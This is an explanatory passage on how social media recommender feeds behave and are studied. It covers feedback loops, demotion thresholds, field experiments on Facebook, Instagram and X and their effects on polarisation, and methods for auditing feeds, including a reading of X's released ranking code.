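Two copies of a recommender with the same average loss can give very different predictions for the same item, according to *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022). In a live feed, the copies then show people different items and learn from different reactions, which can make their predictions differ even more. The original cause of a feed's odd behaviour may therefore be just a random seed.

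### When a small change has a large effect

Causes are harder to trace when a small change can have a large effect. Narayanan simulates an example in which a platform demotes a post, making people less likely to see it without removing it. Without demotion, the post would reach most of the simulated network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10 per cent barely changes its reach, but a 20 per cent cut reduces its reach tenfold, so that it gets no further than the poster's immediate network.

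Simple arithmetic explains why such a cliff can exist. Suppose 100 people see a post, and each view leads to an average of 1.2 new views in the next round of resharing.

| Cut in visibility | New views per view | Views in the 20th round | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 3,834 | Grows until the post runs out of new people |
| 10% | 1.08 | 466 | Grows until the post runs out of new people |
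| 20% | 0.96 | 44 | 2,500 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 3 | 625 |

A post keeps spreading if each view leads to more than one new view, and otherwise dies out. In this example, each view initially leads to 1.2 new views, so the threshold lies between a 10 and a 20 per cent cut. If each view led to 2 new views, the platform would need a cut of more than 50 per cent to stop the spread.

Narayanan's simulation is a stylised model, and he says its specific numbers are not important. In two of his simulated runs with identical settings, a post reaches very different numbers of people, so luck may have affected the tenfold figure.

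A cliff like this also makes demotion hard to test. If the video app tries a 20 per cent cut on 1 per cent of its users, the average number of new views per view falls only from 1.2 to about 1.198, and the post spreads almost as before. The engineers would see the full effect only after applying the cut to most users.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the share of clips with misleading titles in the video app's feed has risen from 2 to 4 per cent in three months. The engineers can narrow down the cause in several steps.

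They begin by trying to reproduce the rise, retraining the current model on the same data and checking whether it still gives about 4 per cent of places to misleading titles. To repeat a training run exactly, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises recording the random states for the starting weights, the order of the data and any randomness added during training, along with the software and hardware. The engineers should also retrain with different seeds. If ten runs all give about 4 per cent, the seed isn't the cause, but if they range from 2 to 6 per cent, it may be. For ads, *On the Factory Floor* (2022) distinguishes disagreement between models on fixed data from disagreement that affects important metrics in the live system, which only a live comparison can detect. The rise may still be real if the engineers can't reproduce it offline,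 because it may depend on how creators and users are responding to the live feed.

Next, the engineers remove one component or weight at a time. In a formula like X's, they can set a weight to zero without retraining the model. If setting the click weight to zero brings the share back to 2 per cent, the rise depends on that weight, at least while everything else stays the same. But this test can give the wrong answer when weights interact. If the click weight and the watch-time weight are each enough to cause the rise, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the engineers may wrongly rule out both. If the rise occurs only when both weights are present, removing either one eliminates it, and each seems responsible for all of it. Testing pairs of weights would reveal these interactions, but a system with 60 weights has 1,770 pairs.

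Removing an input and retraining the model doesn't show how much the original model relied on that input, because the remaining inputs may take over its role. Sculley and colleagues recommend doing this regularly to find inputs that a model doesn't need. They also caution that when two inputs are strongly correlated but only one causes the outcome, a model may weight them equally or even rely on the one that doesn't.

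A held-back group is better evidence of what changed over time. If users who still have the feed from three months ago see misleading titles in 2 per cent of places while other users see them in 4 per cent, the launches since then caused the rise. As at Netflix, the comparison can't identify which launch. If both groups see 4 per cent, the cause must affect both. Perhaps a new kind of creator has joined, or existing creators have changed their titles to suit the new feed.

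The engineers can also replay last week's logged requests through the old and new versions and compare the lists. This shows which clips each version would have chosen from the same candidates, but not how people would have reacted to clips they never saw. Guessing those reactions from the log is risky, as Muralidharan, Cardin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Causality in machine learning*, using the example of a newspaper website that recommends stories.

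Say that visitors read 10 per cent of recommended stories and 1 per cent of the others. Part of this 9-percentage-point gap exists because the site recommends stories that people were likely to read anyway. If the site randomly withholds some recommendations and visitors still read 6 per cent of those stories, recommending a story adds 4 points. This figure is a poor guide to stories that never qualify for recommendation, such as reports on the local chamber of commerce, because the experiment covers only stories that the site would otherwise recommend. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the stories' quality scores, which yields data on stories near the threshold for recommendation, where data is usually most valuable.

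Noise can also help the engineers test for feedback loops. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose adding small random amounts to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions move with them. In the simplest case, the strength of the loop is:

*β* = covariance of the next prediction with the added noise / variance of the added noise

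Today's and tomorrow's predictions for a clip would be similar even without feedback, because they concern the same clip. But the noise added to today's prediction is random, so it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only through feedback. Suppose *β*, the amount tomorrow's prediction rises for each point added to today's, is 0.5. If the engineers permanently add 1 to a clip's score, feedback eventually brings the total increase to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

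Small amounts of noise do little harm to the feed, but estimating *β* then requires a lot of data. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100,000 predictions give a standard error for *β* of 1/(0.1 × √100,000), or about 0.03. Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to past data from a search engine's classifier and tested whether the method could recover it.

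The method works even if the engineers don't know where the loop runs, but it doesn't show them where. It can also miss a loop that involves creators, because they respond to how well misleading titles perform overall. Random changes to individual clips largely cancel out across thousands of clips, so creators would notice nothing. To detect such a loop, the engineers would have to treat some creators' titles differently for long enough for those creators to change what they make.

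### How mysterious these systems are

Narayanan thinks users and algorithms together cause many of the effects that people blame on one or the other. For example, some people say that Twitter's users are too negative, and others that its algorithm rewards negativity. He also thinks researchers are not close to fully observing or explaining the feedback loops between the two, because they lack good methods as well as access to the platforms.

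Edelson, Haugen and McCoy consider it inaccurate and self-serving to portray feeds as untameable, and they compare feeds to cars. Carmakers did not have to fit tempered glass until nearly 30 years after the first Model T went on sale, and broken windows could kill people. In the early 1960s deaths per mile rose, partly because cars were heavier and had more chrome inside. Nobody meant to hurt drivers, but many small choices, made to sell cars, combined to kill thousands of people each year. Independent agencies can now crash-test cars and count deaths, but nobody outside the big platforms can collect comparable data about feeds.

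The two accounts differ in tone, but both hold that the algorithms themselves are easy to describe and that companies should disclose more. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy also call feeds complex systems in which changes to minor components can dramatically alter the risks, and Narayanan makes the same point with his demotion simulation. He thinks Facebook's engineers have "left themselves with so little control" partly because of their own principles. They try to stay neutral about which kinds of content should succeed, and they apply the same optimisation to entertainment, news and health information.

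People still disagree about how much control engineers could have if they wanted it. Facebook's record since its 2018 change supports both sides. Removing the points for angry reactions did what its designers hoped. But Narayanan suspects that a large cut to the weight for reshares backfired, because comments kept their high weight and divisive posts attract comments.

When an outcome is hard to predict, a platform has a reasonable excuse for being surprised by it but a much weaker one for letting it continue, because it can keep a random group of users on the old system and compare them with users on the new one.

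## Measuring what a feed does to its users

Platforms can easily compare random groups of users, but they mostly record behaviour, such as how long people watch and whether they come back. Somebody has to ask users what they think of their political opponents to learn whether a feed changes it. Academics have done this in several large field experiments since 2020, and the results seem to conflict. Switching off Facebook's ranking barely changed political attitudes, switching on X's ranking moved people towards conservative positions, and changing what the ranking rewarded made partisans slightly less hostile.

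### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Meta agreed to let a team of 17 academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could veto a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). (The center's co-director helped to lead the project.)

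For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of users' feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave a random group of the volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others on the ranked one.

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6 to about 4.4 per cent and the share of political content from 13.5 to about 15.6 per cent, but lowered the share of uncivil posts from 3.2 to about 1.8 per cent. It also cut the time people spent on the platform by about a fifth. The volunteers were already heavy users. Those on the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time a day than the average monthly user, compared with 37 per cent more for those on the chronological feed.

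According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team had predicted that a chronological feed would make people less polarised and less informed about the campaign. But the surveys showed no significant change in people's views on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

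Two related experiments kept Facebook's ranking but removed some of the content. One, with about 23,000 participants (Princeton SPIA, 2023), removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. These users ended up knowing slightly less about the news, but their attitudes did not measurably change. The other, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed some of its 23,377 participants about a third less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Again, surveys detected no change in attitudes.

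### What "no effect" ruled out

"No effect" here means no effect large enough for the experiments to detect. Cunningham (2023), an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, complains that hardly anyone who discussed the results mentioned how large an effect would have to be for the experiments to detect it. For affective polarisation, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extended about 0.03 standard deviations either way. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting one rating from the other. If that gap has a standard deviation of 35 points, then 0.03 standard deviations is about one point.

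Affective polarisation changes slowly, so a change of one point is larger than it sounds. In the United States, it grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or about 0.03 a year. The volunteers had been on the changed feed for about six weeks on average when they answered the surveys. If feeds had caused all of the growth, and six weeks on a different feed undid six weeks' worth of it, the effect would have been about 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of what the experiments could detect.

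Cunningham also points out that the experiments changed individual users' feeds but not those of their friends and family, and that Facebook had already cut back partisan content by then. Allowing for such factors, Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, about half of the 40-year rise.

Cunningham nonetheless doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, based on evidence from outside the experiments. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and many other countries with the same platforms have had no similar rise.

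### The emergency measures

A year after the Meta studies came out, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group used the ranked feed, so these changes altered what the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

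Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes could therefore account for a considerable part of that gap.

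A rough calculation of the changes' effect assumes that they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent from 3 November, a period covering a little over half of the experiment, and that nothing else changed. Without them, the ranked feed would have had about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41 per cent less. This estimate is shaky because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of misinformation around the election may have inflated their 24 per cent figure.

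The public can't check because it doesn't know what most of the 63 changes did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Some demoted a post in proportion to a classifier's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a 30 per cent score lost 30 per cent of its distribution. Facebook withdrew these in early December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. On 30 November it had withdrawn another measure, which targeted claims of voter fraud. So the control group's feed changed at least twice in three months.

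Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and pointed out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They had also written in their original paper that the results might differ with another ranking system.

The reply is fair but limited. Random assignment still gives a sound comparison between the two feeds that people had in the autumn of 2020. But the result shows what Facebook's ranking does in an ordinary month only if the ordinary ranking resembles the emergency version. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment could have missed harm that the usual ranking does.

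### What people engage with and what they want

The Meta team studied how months of using a feed change a person's opinions. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and other researchers studied people's immediate reactions to the posts that Twitter's ranking picked for them. Without any help from Twitter, they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological feed of the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated both sets in random order.

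Twitter's ranking algorithm, which mainly predicted engagement, selected angrier political tweets than the chronological feed showed. Readers judged that 62 per cent of the political tweets it selected expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets than after reading the chronological ones.

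People liked their political opponents less when they read the ranked feed, even though it gave those opponents a larger share of the political tweets. Tweets from the other side made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent in the chronological one.

The researchers also asked people, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Ranked tweets did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but ranked political tweets did worse, by 0.18. People seem to read political tweets much as Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest eats chips, emptying the bowl while hoping that somebody will take it away. The comparison seems to fit their reading of other tweets poorly.

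One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. The researchers simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it, then keeping the ten highest-scoring of each person's 20 or so. The resulting feed had less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side, which people had mostly said they did not want. The feed reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other side.

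The researchers improved the rule slightly by putting less hostile tweets first when several had the same stated-preference score. The feed then satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, but with much less hostile content and without favouring the reader's own side. The feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so the result is only a rough indication of what a platform could do with its full supply.

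The ratings also describe how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. A person can feel worse about Republicans for a minute and have the same opinion of them a month later, so this experiment doesn't contradict the one at Meta.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Volunteers in the Meta experiments were used to a ranked feed, so the team could only test the effect of removing it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both removing and introducing one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers hired YouGov, a survey company, to recruit active American users, randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand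 and 1,206 the chronological one.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed, and they moved to the right on several questions. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed, and 40.9 per cent held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, against 33.4 per cent. They also gave more priority to issues that matter more to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. An index of all these policy and news questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

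Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. People who switched differed on the index by 0.02 standard deviations from those who stayed, which was not statistically significant. The sample was three times as large as the one for switching the algorithm on, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the result. The published P-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes −0.12, a shift equal and opposite to the first result.

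Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. They compared the two feeds on users' computers and found that the algorithm showed more conservative posts (17.1 per cent against 14.6), more posts by political activists, and less than half as many posts by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm were also more likely to start following conservative accounts. At the end, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one, against 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts post, so people continue to see posts from those accounts after the algorithm is switched off.

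Suppose someone follows 20 accounts that each post once a day, and two of them belong to activists. Activists then supply 10 per cent of the person's chronological feed. The person tries the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and follows two more activists they discover there. When they switch back, four of the 22 accounts they follow belong to activists, who now supply 18 per cent of the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern in a subset of their users. The chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

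That explains why switching the algorithm off might not undo its effect, but it's less clear that new follows caused the effect. Only about 4 more people in every 100 followed any conservative account, while 6 or 7 in 100 changed their answers about Trump or Zelensky. Some who already followed such accounts may have added more, but others probably changed their minds because of posts the algorithm showed them from accounts they never followed.

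People who started on the chronological feed also differed from the rest. They had chosen that feed, and they were older, whiter and more often college-educated. The asymmetry remains after adjusting for such traits, but the researchers can't rule out that people who like to control their feed also react differently to losing that control. And because Twitter had ranked its feed since 2016, many of these people had presumably seen the algorithm before. The experiment therefore tests turning the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it, which is as close as it could get to testing first exposure on a platform that old.

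About 85 per cent of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and change the order of the posts it selects. They can do this without the platform's permission by using a browser extension, a small program that reorders posts before they reach the screen. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and other researchers used one on X to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The results, published in 2025, showed that after ten days with fewer such posts near the top, people felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

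In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this method to Facebook, X and Reddit at once, and to five rankings. They chose two themselves and picked the other three from competition entries with the help of a panel of judges.

Two rankings used classifiers from Google to move up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. A third replaced the most political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. The fifth added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, chosen to match the user's interests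 and limited to 15 per cent of the feed.

The final sample had 9,386 adults in the United States, whom the team randomly assigned to one of the rankings or to the platforms' own. The control group's posts also passed through the researchers' server with the same delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. But three of the rankings started only in October, and the last full survey was in January, so the attitude results reflect at most about four months of treatment.

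The main measure of polarisation combined the two party ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. In the table, experience and polarisation are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
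|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Posts that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
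| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The gap between the two party ratings was about 40 points on the 100-point scale, and it shrank by 1.5 points. This gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues describe the effect as reversing about two and a half years of growth. On its own, though, the change in ratings was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

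The fall in the combined polarisation measure is also uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing the ten main outcomes the team had listed in advance. In the result's favour, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect in Piccardi's experiment was in that direction too.

Users reported worse experiences. The team asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be depressing and that these rankings brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation nearly as much as adding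 news did, without a significant decline in reported experience.

With all five rankings pooled, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, which Stray and colleagues take as evidence that a platform's own ranking isn't always best even for its business. But the pooled figures are almost identical to those for the two constructive-post rankings alone, so they may reveal little about the other three. A plain average of the five separate estimates for X is +0.13 minutes a day, less than half of the published 0.32, and one of the five rankings cut time on X by half a minute. Total time across the three sites fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

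The team found no significant overall effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news to keep people better informed did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the experiments are lined up by what they changed.

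| What changed | Experiment | Affective polarisation | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking switched off | Guess and colleagues | No significant change, interval about ±0.03 | No significant change |
| Ranking switched off | Gauthier and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Ranking switched on | Gauthier and colleagues | No significant change | 0.12 towards conservative positions |
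| Ranking given new aims | Stray and colleagues | −0.027 | No significant change in support for violence or empathy |

The Meta team's null result on polarisation and the reduction that Stray and colleagues report are hardly in conflict. The reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, which is about the size of effect that the Meta experiments could not have distinguished from zero. The measures aren't identical, but the results differ much less than "no effect" and "a reduction" suggest.

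The shift on X did not show up in measures of polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, such as the Trump investigations, on which people may not yet have firm views. Feelings about the two parties are harder to change in seven weeks. If the researchers had measured only polarisation and party loyalty, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

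Removing an algorithm is a poor test of what it has done, because people still follow the accounts it led them to follow, and the replacement feed has effects of its own. Munger, a social scientist who has written about the Meta studies, notes that a chronological feed can be close to unusable for someone who follows a few very busy pages, because memes bury a friend's baby announcement. Some volunteers in the Meta studies stopped using Facebook altogether, so for them the experiment tested the effect of leaving it.

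Munger proposes measuring how far each experiment moved a feed away from the original. If the top five places go to posts that the normal ranking would have put 3rd, 5th, 7th, 11th and 13th, the differences in rank are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the sum of their squares is 142. If those places go to the posts ranked 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and 25th, the sum is 584. With a number like this for every participant, researchers could check whether people whose feeds changed more also changed their minds more. Nobody can do that from the published results, which record only who was in which group.

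Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect of follows may also explain why leaving a platform changes users' politics but switching off its ranking doesn't. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stayed off Facebook for a month became less polarised. This support is weaker than it looks because, according to Cunningham, the result depends heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's view. Answers to that question would naturally change for anyone who stopped using Facebook. Without it, the effect halves and is no longer significant. The experiment also found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

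Replacing the objective is a more useful test for anyone who wants to build a better feed, because it compares two feeds a platform could run. But a new objective is still a proxy. Stray and colleagues originally included a classifier for nuance, and removed it after finding that it mostly measured comment length.

### What these designs leave unmeasured

Browser extensions like these work on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues admitted only people who said they did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. Even so, about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. For many of them, the experiment probably changed less than a tenth of what they saw. Changing all of it might have a larger effect,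 but nobody knows whether the effect would grow in proportion.

The people who take part are also unusual. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and answered a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates from every group, so the comparison between rankings is still fair, but the results come from Americans willing to let researchers watch their browsers. About 62 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Since the shift on X appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, a sample with a different political mix could have produced a different average.

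Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can also change its ranking during an outsider's experiment without telling anyone. Meta's break-glass measures show that even researchers who work with the company can have a control group whose feed changes during the study.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, politicians and newspapers went on posting as before. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but are a poor way to find the causes of outcomes that arise from people's effects on one another, such as a society's polarisation. Assigning whole towns or states to a ranking would only partly help, because most of the posts people there saw would still come from elsewhere.

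Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would do more good if a platform used them for everyone. Users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists who wanted an audience would have a reason to be constructive. They may well be right, since Polish parties turned negative when they believed Facebook rewarded negativity. But people would also learn to write posts that the classifiers score highly. If a platform had adopted the nuance classifier before anyone noticed its flaw, people could have gained readers by writing more words.

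## Auditing a system from outside

The researchers who ran these experiments could choose questions they could answer with a survey and a browser extension. Someone hired to audit a feed usually starts instead with a client's worry, such as "this video app is bad for young people", and has to turn it into a claim that a test could disprove.

### From a worry to a question

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose describing who is affected, what characterises them, what harm they suffer, how the platform is involved, and what wider effect might follow. In one of their examples, a person in their early twenties is going through a personal crisis. The recommender behind TikTok's For You feed shows them too many videos about self-harm, which might worsen the mental health crisis among young adults.

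A single worry can produce dozens of such scenarios. Some auditors rank them by multiplying each harm's probability by its severity, but Meßmer and Degeling think nobody can objectively quantify either. They would sort scenarios into high and normal priority based on how many people the harm could affect, whether it is reversible, and whether the platform already does something about it. A feed promoting a fake medicine that poisons people would be high priority even if few people take it.

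The self-harm scenario still needs a comparison, because "excessive" has no meaning without one. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) ask the auditor to specify an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. For the video app, the intervention could be to have a new account watch ten sad clips to the end while an otherwise identical account skips them. The outcome is the next 200 clips each account receives, and the metric is the share of them that describe or show self-harm.

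Suppose the auditor runs 50 such pairs, and the share averages 4 per cent for the accounts that watched and 1 per cent for those that skipped. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, its standard error is 6/√50, or about 0.85, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 4.7 points. Clips in the same feed depend on one another, so treating the 10,000 clips in each group as independent would wrongly give a standard error of only 0.22.

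The client may also want to know whether a user can bring the share of self-harm clips back down once it has risen. Sharma and colleagues define reachability as how far users can change their recommendations by changing their reactions. The auditor could have the accounts mark every self-harm clip as "not interested" and count how many more clips they are shown before the share falls back to 1 per cent.

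### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Which steps and signals the system uses | Settings and models kept outside the code, and how people use the feed | Source code, through a public release, a contract or the law |
| Scraping (automatic copying of public pages) | What is on the platform and how it changes | Personalised recommendations | No cooperation, but the platform's terms often forbid it |
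| Automated test accounts | How the feed reacts to behaviour that the auditor controls | How real people behave | No cooperation, but most platforms forbid them |
| Donated user data | What real users received | People who don't volunteer, and often the volunteers' older history | Users' consent and strict data protection |
| Internal experiments | What a change did to large random groups of users | Anything the company didn't test or record | The company's cooperation or a legal right |

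Test accounts suit the self-harm question because the auditor decides what each one watches. The paired ads that revealed skewed delivery at Meta relied on the same kind of control. Meßmer and Degeling describe a study by Haroon and colleagues, who trained 100,000 YouTube accounts by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning. Haroon's team concluded that the recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, to increasingly radical content. But few people watch that way, so the study is better evidence of what the recommender can do than of what it usually does. A platform may also detect automated accounts and treat them differently.

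Donated data can show how often real users have the same experience as the test accounts. The DataSkop project collected YouTube recommendations from volunteers before Germany's 2021 election. It recruited them through public channels, which reached some groups more easily than others, so its figures don't represent all users. An auditor who uses both methods can check whether a drift in the test accounts' feeds also appears in volunteers' feeds.

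Researchers can also collect data through an interface the platform provides. Dhiraj Murthy used YouTube's interface to look for Islamic State videos. They could be found in 2016, though not easily, and by 2020 YouTube appeared to have acted against them. This method couldn't show whether someone with a long viewing history would have received the same recommendations. Such interfaces have become scarcer. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

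An auditor who works with the company's permission can see much more, but may lose independence. When researchers examined the code of Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants, critics objected that Pymetrics had funded the study and that the study covered only technical matters. Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which a platform uses an audit to legitimise what it already does. An auditor should therefore agree with the company on the question, and on the right to publish the answer, before seeing any data.

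### Reading X's code backwards

When Twitter first published its code in 2023, Elon Musk said that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how far that was true of the version that X released in September 2025. They had little earlier work to follow. A review of 176 algorithm audits had found only one that read source code, and it wasn't about a recommender system.

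The 2025 release has about 615,000 lines of code, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They listed the components that X had described as live or new, such as those that use its language model Grok. Then, starting from the code that assembles the finished timeline, they traced each decision back to whatever produced its inputs. Each trail ended either in code they could read or in something missing from the release. AI models helped them find references across the files, and they checked every claim against the code themselves.

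A reply written by a paying subscriber illustrates the method. The system considers it for a user who doesn't follow the subscriber. About 35 sources could supply such posts, but settings outside the code determine which ones run. A rule in the code then requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old. The system fetches the subscriber's status from a database that isn't in the release, and a model called Navi, also missing from the release, predicts 15 possible reactions. Two multipliers of 0.75, one for strangers' posts and one for replies, reduce the score to 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its original value, unless X has changed the multipliers. Four filters, if X has switched them on, then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

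Bekavac and Mayer sort the components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect. They found 13 "dead ends", their term for points where running code depends on something missing.

| Class | What the release contains | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The 48-hour limit | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings X uses | The multiplier for strangers' posts | 3 |
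| III. Interface only | The request to another system and the type of answer | Grok's labels for each post | 6 |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways into the feed | 4 |

An auditor must also check that the code is in use. X rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three older versions of the system in the files, and nothing in the release calls them any more. These versions contain 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped this check might have cited those filters as evidence that X was suppressing its competitors. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made mistakes of this kind themselves without it.

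The subscriber boosts that Twitter published in 2023 are also gone or no longer run. But the author's subscription status is still an input to the ranking model, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. Outsiders can't tell from the code whether it has, but X could find out by scoring pairs of posts that are identical except for whether the author pays.

Another label records whether Grok classifies a post as left-wing, right-wing or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the system can log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user. That logging is off by default, but outsiders can't tell from the release whether X has turned it on or what else might read the logs.

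### Thirty weights of zero

The ranking score is the clearest example of what outsiders can't learn from code. The 2025 release contains 30 settings for the score's weights, all with a default value of 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, whatever the model predicted, so X must supply the real weights when the system runs.

In the example of how X ranks its feed, post A was more likely to get a like and post B was more likely to get a reply. B came first only if a reply counted for more than ten likes. An auditor with the 2025 code would know that X predicts both reactions, but without the weights would not know which post X would show first. The weights determine whether the feed favours posts that people like or posts that they argue with.

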